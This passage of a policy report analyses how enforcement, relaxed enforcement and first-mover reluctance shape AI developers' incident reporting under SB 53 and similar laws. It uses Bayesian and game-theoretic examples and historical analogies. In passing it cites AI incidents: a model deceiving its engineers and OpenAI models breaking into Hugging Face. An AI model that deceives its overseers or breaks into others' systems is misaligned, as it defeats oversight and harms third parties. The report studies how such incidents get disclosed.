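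The findings suggest that one dramatic lawsuit would do more to get frameworks published than to get them followed, because following a plan depends on continuous attention. That attention need not come from a regulator. Short told Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". Researchers already do some of this monitoring for AI frameworks by comparing each system card with the developer's plan, but they cannot see inside the company.

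### Whether the results apply to AI developers

The mills had already reported their violations to regulators, so a fine changed how likely they thought they were to be punished, not how likely they thought they were to be detected. Among the AI duties, the closest equivalent is a visible omission, such as a missing framework. A fine for a concealed incident would have a similar effect only if it also showed that the regulator can discover concealment. If a regulator instead fined a developer based on its own candid report, rivals might learn to report less.

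All ten or so large AI developers would hear about a case against one of them, so the poor awareness that Thornton and colleagues found should not be a problem. But a small enforcement office that spends two years suing one developer has fewer people left to pursue the others, and rivals that know this could feel safer while the case lasts.

The evidence on company size is mixed. Gunningham and colleagues found that small and medium-sized firms worried far more than large ones about deterrence of any kind. But in the telephone survey, companies with 100 or more employees were more likely than smaller ones to have acted after hearing about a penalty. A large developer can withstand losing a case, but it also employs people to read about cases and change procedures. Its lawyers are likely to tighten the documents first, which improves filing compliance more than substantive compliance.

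The best reason to expect a larger effect among AI developers is that their duties are new. The survey took place more than 25 years after serious environmental enforcement began in the United States, and the median manager already put the chance of detection for a serious violation at 70%, so another case could not add much. Thornton and colleagues caution that individual cases may matter more when a regime is new. AI developers have almost no record to judge their regulators by, and a first ruling would also settle what the law means, for example when a developer has "discovered" an incident.

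Publicity might also work differently for AI developers, because journalists already write about the leading ones every day, whereas a press release about an unknown factory is news to its town. On the other hand, AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily move to a rival, so they may have the kind of influence that Johnson attributes to workers in strongly unionised areas, although nobody has tested this.

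### Revising an estimate after a case

Bayes' rule shows how far a case should move a developer's estimate. In this invented example, the developer thinks that its regulator is one of two types. A watchful regulator would detect 30% of concealed incidents, and a passive one 5%. The developer puts the chance that its regulator is watchful at 20%, so its estimate of the detection probability is

0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 10%

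Then the regulator publicly charges a rival with concealing an incident. The developer thinks that a watchful regulator has a 60% chance of bringing such a charge in any year, and a passive one 15%. Bayes' rule gives the new chance that the regulator is watchful:

(0.60 × 0.20) ÷ (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80) = 50%

The estimated detection probability becomes 0.50 × 30% + 0.50 × 5%, or 17.5%. The same method applies to other events, including a year in which nothing happens.

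| Event | Chance in a year if watchful | Chance in a year if passive | New chance that the regulator is watchful | New detection estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for concealing an incident | 60% | 15% | 50% | 17.5% |
| No charge for concealment | 40% | 85% | 11% | 7.6% |
| Charge for harm that a model caused | 50% | 40% | 24% | 11% |

How much a developer learns from an enforcement case depends on how much more likely that case is under a regulator that looks for concealment than under one that doesn't. Even a regulator that never looks may sue over a disaster that everyone saw, so a developer learns little from such a suit about how likely concealment is to be detected.

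A case also helps a regulator more if it comes early than if it follows years without a charge. After three years without a charge, the estimate falls to 5.6%, and a charge in the fourth year raises it only to 7.4%. These figures assume that regulators never change type. A developer that thinks they can change, as Shimshack and Ward assume mills do, would react more strongly to the late charge, but the early case would still help the regulator more.

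The expected penalty can stay small even when developers raise their estimate of the chance of detection. Under the earlier assumptions of a 20% chance of sanction and a $1 million fine, California's expected penalty for a concealed incident rises from $20,000 to $35,000. If the state also wins its case, and developers raise their estimate of the chance of sanction to 50%, the expected penalty is $87,500. The developer whose new model would earn $1 billion in its first year would make that much in about 45 minutes. The same changes in the EU would raise the expected penalty from $12 million to $52.5 million, or about 19 days of sales.

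### When a complaint leads to no public action

Outsiders sometimes accuse a developer of breaking its framework, as they did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model, and other developers then watch what the authorities do. A public complaint shows that someone outside the company can spot a violation, which should make other developers think they are more likely to be caught. If no public action follows, it should also make them think a sanction is less likely.

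Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a regulator is strict and punishes 60% of the violations it knows about, and an 80% chance that it is lenient and punishes 10%. They should then expect it to punish 20% of known violations. If a well-founded complaint leads to no punishment, then by Bayes' rule they should put the chance that the regulator is strict at 10%, and the chance that it will punish a known violation at 15%. If they think the complaint had only an even chance of being right, the chance of punishment falls only to about 18%.

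A regulator may say nothing after a complaint because it found no violation, settled the matter privately or has not finished investigating. The accused developer usually knows more about this than its rivals do, so the rivals may feel reassured while the regulator is still questioning the accused firm. The regulator can avoid misleading them by announcing when it has closed a complaint and why.

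Regulators can also send letters or request information without imposing a fine. Formal notices made no detectable difference at the mills, which is a reason to expect little from the EU AI Office's information requests alone. But the mills could judge a notice by years of past enforcement, while AI developers do not yet know what follows an information request.

### A checklist for rating a case

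Five questions help to judge how much a case is likely to change the behaviour of other developers.

| Question | Strong signal | Weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the charge the reporting failure itself? | A fine for concealing an incident | A suit over the harm that a model caused |
| How similar is the target to its peers? | A leading developer that did what others also do | A firm that others regard as unusually reckless |
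| How public is the case? | A named firm and a detailed account of the violation | A confidential settlement |
| How large is the sanction against revenue? | Several per cent of revenue, or loss of permission to operate | $1 million for a firm that earns billions |
| Has the enforcer won? | A final ruling or an admission | A pending or dismissed case |

The specific charge matters most, as the Bayesian example illustrates. California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit shows developers that the state is willing to sue, but not much about how it would treat a missing report. By contrast, when American prosecutors charged unregistered foreign agents, they treated the failure to register as an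 offence in its own right.

There is good evidence that an enforcement case has more effect on firms that are similar to the one penalized. Johnson measured the strongest effects nearby and in the same sector, and Shimshack and Ward measured theirs under the same regulator. A Californian case should therefore influence compliance more in California than in Europe. It may also have more influence in New York and Illinois than in Europe, because their laws use nearly the same definitions as California's.

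Enforcement cases do not always get much publicity. When Thornton and colleagues checked 40 EPA press releases about penalties, only ten had received wide media coverage, generally those with fines above $4 million or unusually long prison sentences. For well-known AI developers, coverage is almost certain, and the detail of the published account matters more, because rivals can correct a specific failure only if they know what it was.

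Researchers disagree about how much the size of a sanction matters. At the mills, a 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1% more. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, environmental managers choosing between hypothetical scenarios responded as strongly to larger fines as to more likely ones. Real behaviour is usually better evidence than hypothetical choices, but none of the mills' fines exceeded $600,000, so they don't show how a company would react to a fine of 3% of its turnover.

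There is little evidence on how unfinished cases affect other firms. The mill fines and the eight cases in the survey were all complete, although OSHA issued its press releases as soon as it set the penalties. Filing a lawsuit can frighten the defendant's rivals, but if the enforcer loses, they might end up more confident than before.

A forecaster can use the ratings to adjust the base rate. In the survey, 10% to 20% of firms responded to a case, while violations at the mills fell by 64%. The evidence suggests a reduction in violations somewhere between these figures, but any specific adjustment is a judgement. If all five answers are strong, it is reasonable to cut the expected share of omissions by 40% for the first year and 20% for the second. If the charge is for something other than the reporting failure, a cut of at most 10% is more reasonable.

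For incidents that stay inside a company, the midpoint of the starting range is a 45% reporting rate. A strong enforcement case would raise that rate to 67%, while a suit over some other wrong would raise it only to about 50%.

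## What happens to compliance when a new administration stops enforcing

When a new administration stops enforcing a reporting duty, the duty remains law, but firms know that nobody is likely to punish them for ignoring it. Some stop filing, and some keep filing but put less work into it. Others carry on as before, because they expect enforcement to return or because customers and investors still want the information. Firms have responded in all of these ways under American laws on company ownership, minerals from war zones and foreign lobbying.

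### Ownership reports

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small American companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned or controlled them, so that criminals could not hide money behind anonymous companies. Wilful failure to report could bring civil fines or up to two years in prison.

FinCEN began accepting reports on 1 January 2024 and gave existing companies a year to file. Most had not filed by November 2024, when FinCEN had received 6.5 million of about 32 million expected reports, according to The Tax Adviser's *BOI update*. PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports* puts the total at 9.5 million in early December, with another million arriving each week.

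On 3 December 2024 a federal court in Texas suspended the beneficial ownership reporting duty nationwide. Companies still filed nearly 4.5 million reports between then and 16 January 2025, according to CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025), although the duty was back in force for only three of those days. Sean Flynn, whose company helps businesses file, said many clients had spent months working out who owned what and preferred to finish the job. Other clients prepared their reports and waited. The duty could also return at short notice. When the suspension briefly lapsed on 23 December, FinCEN extended the year-end deadline by only 13 days.

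The courts had lifted their orders by 18 February 2025, but on 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not fine American citizens or domestic companies, even after it changed the rules. Foley & Lardner's *Treasury Department Announces Suspension of Enforcement of Corporate Transparency Act* (2025) quotes the statement. On 26 March FinCEN exempted them from reporting, which cut the number of covered companies from about 32.5 million to 124,000, according to *Illicit Finance* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

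New filings fell by more than 90%. Companies were filing nearly 400,000 reports a week in the first half of January 2025. Between then and March 2026, the total number of reports rose from 14.5 million to 16.4 million, or about 30,000 a week. That average includes the weeks before the Treasury's announcement, so the rate afterward was probably even lower.

Most of this fall was lawful, because domestic companies no longer had a duty to report. Their exemption came only 24 days after the promise not to fine them, which was too soon to show how they would have treated a duty that carried no penalty. Foreign companies are a better test because they still had to file by 25 April 2025. By the end of that year, FinCEN had about 15,000 of their reports, according to Treasury OIG's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026). If the estimate of 124,000 covered companies is right, about 12% had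 filed. Some foreign companies may have thought that the law no longer applied to anyone.

The 16.4 million reports equal about half of the 32.5 million companies originally covered. The share of companies that filed must be somewhat lower, because the total includes corrections and updates, but it is still high for a duty whose main deadline never took effect as planned.

Companies that waited did better than those that filed early. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption for domestic companies permanent and announced that it would delete their data (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). A federal appeals court had upheld the Corporate Transparency Act in December 2025. The Treasury could end the duty for domestic companies without a final defeat in court because Congress had given it the power to exempt whole classes of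 company.

The government was also making little use of the reports, and a false report is unlikely to be discovered if nobody reads it. Searches by the six federal agencies with trial access fell sharply in October 2024, before the first court order, and GAO found that they generally stayed low through March 2026. Three of the agencies left the trial.

### Conflict minerals

A 2012 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires American listed companies to report each year on whether their products contain tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold that may have come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining. A company first makes a basic inquiry into the minerals' origin. If this suggests a link to the region, it must investigate its suppliers and file a longer report.

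On 7 April 2017, less than three months into a new administration, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that filed only the short form. Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Statement Gives Partial Relief Under Conflict Minerals Rule* (2017) explains that this let companies skip the detailed investigation and the longer report. The relief was still in effect in May 2026, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

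GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) counted the filings and examined a random sample of 100 from each year to see what companies had found out.

| Year of filing | Companies that filed | Share that reached a preliminary finding on the minerals' origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 49% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 53% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 50% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% |
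| 2021 | 1,021 | 66% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% |

Filings were already falling by about 3.5% a year from 2014 to 2016, before the staff's statement. They fell by 5.3% in 2017, the largest drop of any year. The statement came about seven weeks before that year's deadline. From 2017 to 2022, filings fell by 2.9% a year. If the statement caused the whole difference between the 2017 drop and the earlier trend, it reduced filings by about 20 out of more than 1,200.

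SEC officials told GAO that mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes in business practices may explain the long decline in filings. People in the industry also pointed to a belief that the SEC was unlikely to punish anyone. Nobody can tell how much each of these contributed, because there is no list of the companies that should have filed.

The reports did not become noticeably less thorough either. An estimated 94% of filers investigated their suppliers in 2023, even though the staff's statement had in effect made this optional for many of them. The share that reached a preliminary finding on origin was 14 percentage points higher than in 2015, though each yearly estimate could be off by as much as ten points. Some of the improvement may only reflect which companies filed. The samples leave out companies that didn't file, so if careless companies stopped filing, the average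 report would improve even if no company changed its work.

Despite more effort, 62% of the companies that investigated in 2023 still could not determine where their minerals came from, and only 15% could tell whether the minerals had benefited armed groups.

The SEC was not the only audience for these reports. Soon after its staff's statement, lawyers writing in JD Supra's *Conflict Minerals* reminded clients that customers, investors, employees and campaigners would keep scrutinising them, and noted that most of that year's work was already done. Later that summer, a study of 1,153 filings found that companies remained committed to the investigations, according to Chemical Watch's *Conflict Minerals* (2017).

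But customer pressure does not reach every company. In interviews for GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023), some people in the industry said that certain companies reported more than the rule required. Others thought that some companies filed incomplete reports, or none, because they expected no enforcement.

### Foreign agents

Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, people who do political or public relations work in the United States for foreign governments, companies or other foreign clients must register with the Justice Department unless exempt. This duty is more like AI incident reporting than the minerals rule is, because outsiders often cannot tell that an unregistered agent has a foreign client.

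For decades the department rarely punished anyone for failing to register. Prosecutors brought seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2016, according to *Deputy Assistant Attorney General for the National Security Division Adam Hickey*, a speech Hickey gave while helping to oversee the law. Active registrations in 2014 were 60% below their late-1980s peak, a fall of roughly 3.5% a year.

The fall had other causes besides weak enforcement. The department began to charge filing fees in 1993, and Caplin & Drysdale's *A History of the FARA Unit* suggests the fees may have caused much of the fall. A 1995 law also let many lobbyists for foreign companies register under a different act.

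People also gave the department worse information. Hickey said some answers to its voluntary requests for information were incomplete or misleading, and some people selected documents to suggest they did not need to register. One political consultant denied having any relevant documents, but investigators searched and found some. Officials too often accepted such answers because they thought they had no choice.

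Enforcement then picked up again. An internal audit criticised the department in September 2016, and in October 2017 the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election announced charges that included failure to register. Holland & Knight (2018) reported that new registrations rose from 69 in 2016 to 102 in 2017, and Hickey put the 2019 figure at twice that of 2016. Active registrations rose 34%, from 367 in the second half of 2015 to 492 in the second half of 2021 (Congressional Research Service, 2019, 2024).

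The prosecutions probably caused some of this rise, but not all of it. New registrations had already grown from 45 in 2010 to 69 in 2016, according to Justice Department figures. Holland & Knight also mentions the 2016 audit, bills in Congress and the publicity when agents of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, registered in November 2017.

In a February 2025 memo quoted by FARA.us, a website about the Foreign Agents Registration Act, Attorney General Pamela Bondi limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage and told the unit that enforces the law to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. Prosecutors still continued with their existing cases. In one of them, they maintained that the law covers work for any undisclosed foreign client, including a close American ally, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). An agent deciding whether to register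 therefore faced a lower risk of prosecution than in 2019, but probably a higher one than in 2010.

### A pause in pollution enforcement

All these cases concern paperwork, but relaxing a reporting duty may also change the conduct that the reports describe. On 26 March 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to fine companies that missed routine monitoring and reporting because of the COVID-19 pandemic. It ended the policy that August.

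*The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Persico and Johnson, 2021) compares counties that had many industrial sites reporting toxic releases with counties that had few. After the announcement, air pollution rose in the more industrial counties relative to the others. This comparison helps separate the effect of the policy from that of the nationwide drop in traffic. It cannot fully rule out that the pandemic affected industrial areas differently in other ways, but the result is a reason not to judge relaxed enforcement by companies' filings alone.

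### When a later enforcer can still punish

A firm that ignores a duty under a passive enforcer still runs the risk that the next one will be stricter. How much this matters depends on the limitation period, the time within which an enforcer must start a case. For a firm that expects no punishment from the current enforcer,

expected penalty = chance that a strict enforcer takes over in time × expected penalty under a strict enforcer

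The US government usually has five years to seek civil penalties for breaking a federal rule, and a president's term is four years, so a company that breaks a rule under one administration can still face a case under the next. The SEC staff's statement on minerals therefore gives companies only limited assurance, because it describes what the staff intend to recommend and later staff could withdraw it.

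AI developers may have less to fear from a later administration under state law. California generally allows one year for suits that seek a statutory penalty for the state, unless the particular law sets another period. If that limit applies to SB 53, a developer that conceals an incident early in a passive attorney general's four-year term could be safe from such a suit before the next attorney general takes office. A court might, however, count the year from when the state discovers the concealment.

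Suppose an active attorney general would create an expected penalty of $20,000 for a concealed incident, as in the earlier estimate. If the current attorney general is not enforcing and there is a 50% chance that the next one will, the expected penalty is $10,000, provided the time limit for suing extends into the next term. With a one-year limit, the expected penalty is zero for incidents concealed during most of the current term. A missing framework is different because the omission continues. A new attorney general who finds no framework on a developer's website could sue that day, whatever happened under the predecessor.

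Private suits can also push companies to comply when the government stops enforcing a duty. American clean air and clean water laws let citizens sue polluters directly, often using the companies' own monitoring reports as evidence. AI developers face less of this pressure because only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53. Shareholders and injured people can still sue under other laws, but a late or missing report may not have caused them any loss.

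A second government that imposes the same duty offers stronger protection. If California stops enforcing, a developer that must still publish its framework for New York saves little by withdrawing it in California, because Californians can read it online anyway. If each of the three attorneys general had an independent 20% chance of being passive, all three would be passive less than 1% of the time. The true figure is higher because the same political changes can affect all three, but it is still well below 20%.

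### The federal campaign against state AI laws

A president can cancel an executive order in a day, as Donald Trump did with the 2023 order that required compute reports, but only Congress or a court can override a state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to achieve some of the same result without Congress. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example for unconstitutionally regulating commerce between states. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them, and asked for a draft federal law to replace them.

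States kept legislating despite the order. New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law both came after it, and SB 53 remains in force in California.

The greater risk is a successful lawsuit, because the three laws are similar. If a court rules that California may not require safety frameworks from companies whose models serve the whole country, that ruling would also threaten the New York and Illinois laws, and the protection of having three enforcers could disappear all at once.

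Judging by the ownership reports, developers would probably leave their existing frameworks online if a court suspended the state duties during an appeal, since they had already done the work and might need them again. They would have less reason to prepare new documents, such as the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. If the suspension became permanent, confidential reports to the states would probably stop almost entirely. Public frameworks would be more likely to survive, because customers read them and because developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised to keep one.

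Congress could also preempt the state laws. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. After that, a bill would need their support and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so a law that only cancelled the state duties is unlikely before 2029. A compromise that replaced them with federal duties seems more likely, but it would move enforcement to agencies that answer to the president, leaving it open to the kind of reversal that ended the ownership reports.

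### Who holds the enforcing offices

The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are elected separately from their governors, so a governor who dislikes an AI law cannot order them to ignore it. All three offices were on the ballot in November 2026. The winners' terms run from January 2027 to January 2031, past the 2028 presidential election.

Democrats held all three attorney general offices going into the 2026 elections: Rob Bonta in California, Letitia James in New York and Kwame Raoul in Illinois. No Republican had won any of these offices since 1998. An attorney general is therefore unlikely to suddenly turn against the laws, but even one who supports them may assign few staff to enforce them. New York City, for example, barely enforced its own law on hiring software.

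Governors have more direct influence over the agencies that receive the reports, because they appoint the agency heads. California gets a new governor in January 2027, because Gavin Newsom could not run for a third term. If a governor lost interest, the agencies could leave incident reports unread, and the Attorney General might never learn of a problem worth pursuing.

None of these officials could easily repeat what the Treasury did with ownership reports. In California, for instance, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of who is covered, but only the legislature can adopt them.

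### Postponement in Europe

In Europe the political risk has mostly been delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring or medical devices, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The Commission proposed moving those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

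The proposal did not postpone the core duties on general-purpose models, and the AI Office's power to enforce them began on schedule, so the delay gives developers of frontier models no extra time to meet those duties. But it shows that the EU will reopen the Act when industry and governments complain, so a developer might put off expensive work in the hope of another amendment. The current Commission's term runs until late 2029, which makes an abrupt change of enforcement policy less likely than in the United States.

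### How much to adjust a forecast

In the minerals and foreign-agent cases, filings fell by about 3% to 4% a year, which suggests that compliance declines slowly when a duty remains but enforcement is weak. Other causes contributed to both declines, so this range is closer to an upper limit on the effect of weak enforcement than to an average. At 3.5% a year, a 90% filing rate would fall to 78% after a four-year term, or about one more missing framework among ten developers.

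| What changes | Closest case | Adjustment to the expected filing rate |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer goes quiet, but the duty remains | Conflict minerals; foreign agents before 2017 | Reduce by up to 4% a year |
| A court suspends the duty and an appeal is pending | Ownership reports, December 2024 to January 2025 | Little change for finished documents; a larger cut for new ones |
| The government removes the duty for good | Ownership reports after March 2025 | Cut new filings by about 90%, unless another government or customers require the same document |

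These adjustments apply to whether developers file reports. A lack of enforcement probably reduces compliance more when omissions are hidden, because customers and journalists cannot substitute for the enforcer. The foreign-agent figures cannot measure this effect, since nobody knows how many agents should have registered. If an enforcer has announced that it will not pursue internal incidents, it is reasonable to use the lower half of the 30% to 60% range for them.

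## Why firms hesitate to be the first to report

Even when a regulator enforces the law consistently, a developer may keep an incident to itself because its rivals have reported nothing. If ten developers have each had a similar incident and only one makes it public, that one looks the most dangerous, although it has behaved best. This unwillingness to report candidly before others do, called first-mover reluctance, can keep firms silent even when each would report if the rest did.

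### Why silence should look bad, and often doesn't

A well-known argument in economics implies that this silence should not last. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they infer that a seller who says nothing has none. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by giving the true number.

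Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year. In the process economists call unravelling, the best seller discloses first, then the best of those remaining, until only the worst is silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the argument, and most of them fail for AI incidents. If they all held, customers would assume the worst of any silent developer, and the law would hardly need to require reports.

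| Assumption | Does it hold for AI incidents? |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single, well-defined dimension | No. A stolen model and a deceptive one are different problems |
| Sellers know their own quality, and buyers don't | Partly. Developers may miss incidents too |
| Disclosure costs nothing | No. It takes staff time and invites scrutiny and lawsuits |
| Sellers don't respond strategically to one another | No. About ten large developers watch each other closely |
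| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | Partly. Some care much more about capability than safety |
| Buyers all want the same thing | No. A hospital and a games studio worry about different failures |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful, judging by experiments |
| Buyers know how quality varies across the market | No. Nobody knows how common incidents are |

Grossman's example also requires buyers to know that the seller has something to disclose, but outsiders don't know whether a developer has had an incident. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that this uncertainty lets sellers with bad news pass for sellers with no news. For example, a customer might pay $1 million for a model from a developer that has had no incidents, but only $500,000 if there has been one. If the customer thinks that 20% of silent developers are hiding an incident, it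 will pay any silent developer $900,000. A developer with an incident therefore gets $400,000 more by staying silent than by reporting.

Developers without incidents would like to set themselves apart, but they would have to prove that nothing happened, which is much harder to check than the number of apples in a box. Unravelling, in which each firm discloses to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, has to start with the firm with the best record. If that firm can't prove its record, unravelling may never start.

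Reports are also hard to compare. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks, just as Tesla's data collection made its cars appear in more crash reports.

People tend to be too trusting when others withhold information, even in a simple setting. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 participants played a game in which one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and the other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. In theory, everyone with a 2 or above should reveal it. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 did, but most players with a 2 hid it, and this paid off because the guessers were not suspicious enough. Over 45 rounds, behaviour reached the predicted outcome only when players learned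 the true number after every round, and customers of AI developers rarely get such feedback.

Rivals may also all prefer to keep quiet. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, which were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking even if their own brand was less harmful, because the news could reduce demand for all cigarettes. A report that one model had deceived its engineers could similarly worry every developer's customers.

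### Two firms waiting for each other

An example shows when reluctance to report first matters. Two developers, A and B, have each had the same kind of incident. Reporting it costs $10 million in staff time and extra scrutiny. A developer that reports alone also loses $20 million in contracts, half of which go to its rival. Getting caught after staying silent costs $50 million. A silent developer has a 10% chance of being caught if its rival is also silent, but a 50% chance if its rival reports, because the regulator then asks whether the same thing has happened elsewhere.

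| Result in $ millions | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A: −10, B: −10 | A: −30, B: −15 |
| **A stays silent** | A: −15, B: −30 | A: −5, B: −5 |

If B reports, A loses less by reporting too. If B stays silent, A loses less by staying silent. Where q is the chance that B will report, A should report when

10q + 30(1 − q) ≤ 15q + 5(1 − q)

Firm A is better off reporting only if the chance that firm B will report is at least 83%. The firms are also unlikely to agree to report, because they lose less when both stay silent than when both report.

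Confidential reporting makes a large difference. If customers never learn who reported, A pays $10 million for reporting whatever B does. Silence costs A $25 million if B reports and $5 million if B does not, so A should report if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that B will. If the regulator could also raise the chance of catching two silent firms above 20%, reporting would cost A less than silence whatever B did.

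The example depends on one firm's report making the other more likely to be caught. If A's chance of being caught stayed at 10%, A would do better by staying silent even when B reported publicly. A developer with no reason to fear a rival's report has no reason to report, whether or not the rival goes first.

### What companies lose by disclosing

The best evidence on early disclosure comes from a study of cyberattacks on American listed companies between 2010 and 2015, which Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarise in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Shares fell by an average of 0.3% over three days and 0.72% over a month when a company disclosed an attack immediately, compared with 1.5% and 3.56% when it kept quiet and outsiders found out.

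The companies that stayed silent may have calculated correctly, even though disclosure looks cheap in this comparison. They tended to hide the more serious attacks, which would have cost more to disclose. The comparison also includes only 47 hidden attacks, all of which came to light. No study can count the companies that kept an attack secret for good and so avoided the loss altogether.

Amir and his colleagues used the share prices to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose. In their model, a manager discloses an attack if the resulting loss is no larger than the discount that investors already apply to a silent company. That discount is the chance that the company is hiding an attack, times the average damage from hidden attacks. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss that managers will disclose, that largest loss is twice the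 average, or 1.44%. The estimate is then

1.44% ÷ 3.56% = 40%

Managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one occurred. This estimate is rough, falling to 20% under the least demanding assumption about how losses are spread and rising to 69% when the calculation uses companies' own damage estimates instead of share prices. But it fits the idea that firms mostly report what outsiders already suspect.

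Firms probably stay silent largely because they fear lawsuits, which follow almost every disclosed cyberattack. The effects on a company can also outlast the fall in its share price. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found changes in companies' policies for up to five years after they were first announced to have been hacked.

A clear legal duty seems to make firms more likely to report. Companies incorporated in states that require them to tell the attorney general about certain breaches hid 12% of attacks, compared with 19% for companies incorporated elsewhere, although this difference could be due to chance. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) also found that managers were less likely to trade on their knowledge of an undisclosed attack where state law clearly required them to report it than where disclosure depended on their own judgement. The AI laws will require developers to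 use such judgement, for example when deciding whether a model's deception "materially" raised catastrophic risk.

Regulators have also punished companies for reporting their own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe American companies that found unlawful emissions from practices they had thought harmless, told the regulators, and received significant fines. The best-known was the brewer Coors, which Colorado fined about $1 million in 1993, though the company later settled for much less. Such cases give firms a reason not to look for problems. Officials also questioned OpenAI after it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

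### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake, but only that airline's pilots had heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began receiving the reports instead in 1976.

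A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. The protection has limits:

- The violation must have been unintentional.
- It must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA has received about two million safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. It removes names from the reports before sharing what it has learned, and the FAA is not allowed to use them for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime.

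That total shows that many people will report their mistakes if they trust the recipient and gain some protection, but not what share of their mistakes they report. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) cites a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that neither agency had a formal national programme to measure the scheme's effectiveness.

In aviation, individuals report near misses, so an airline doesn't have to worry about looking worse than its rivals. A similar system could let AI engineers report near misses to a body with no power to punish their employer. But engineers have no licence to protect, so they would gain less from immunity than pilots do and would care more about keeping their jobs.

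### Cartel members who race to confess

Companies that secretly fix prices have an even stronger reason to stay silent, because a confession exposes them to criminal charges. From 1978, the US Justice Department could spare a company that confessed, but prosecutors kept wide discretion, and only about one company a year applied. In August 1993 the department made three changes:

- The first company to report a cartel would receive immunity automatically if no investigation had begun and it met the other conditions.
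- A company could still qualify after an investigation had begun.
- If a company qualified automatically, its cooperating directors and employees would also escape prosecution.

To qualify for leniency from the US Justice Department, a company in a cartel had to stop taking part, cooperate fully and compensate victims where possible, and it could not have been the cartel's leader. By the early 2000s, the department was receiving more than one leniency application a month. In a vitamin price-fixing case, Rhône-Poulenc cooperated and paid no criminal fine, while in 1999 Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay $500 million and BASF $225 million.

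Under the 1993 policy, once one member confesses, the others lose their chance of full immunity and face a witness who can prove their guilt. Each member therefore has a reason to report even if it only suspects that another might.

AI developers rarely have evidence about incidents inside a rival, which gives them less reason to race each other to report. A race is more likely when two organisations know about the same incident, such as a developer and the customer whose network its model damaged. When only the developer knows about an incident, rewarding only the first reporter would do little, and it could discourage other developers from admitting to similar problems later.

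### Polluters who turn themselves in

The EPA offers leniency to every company that qualifies. Under its Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company that finds a violation through regular self-audits can avoid the entire "gravity" part of the fine, which is based on the violation's seriousness. The company must report the violation within 21 days, usually correct it within 60, take steps to prevent a recurrence, and cooperate with the agency. If it found the violation another way, the gravity part is reduced by 75%. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

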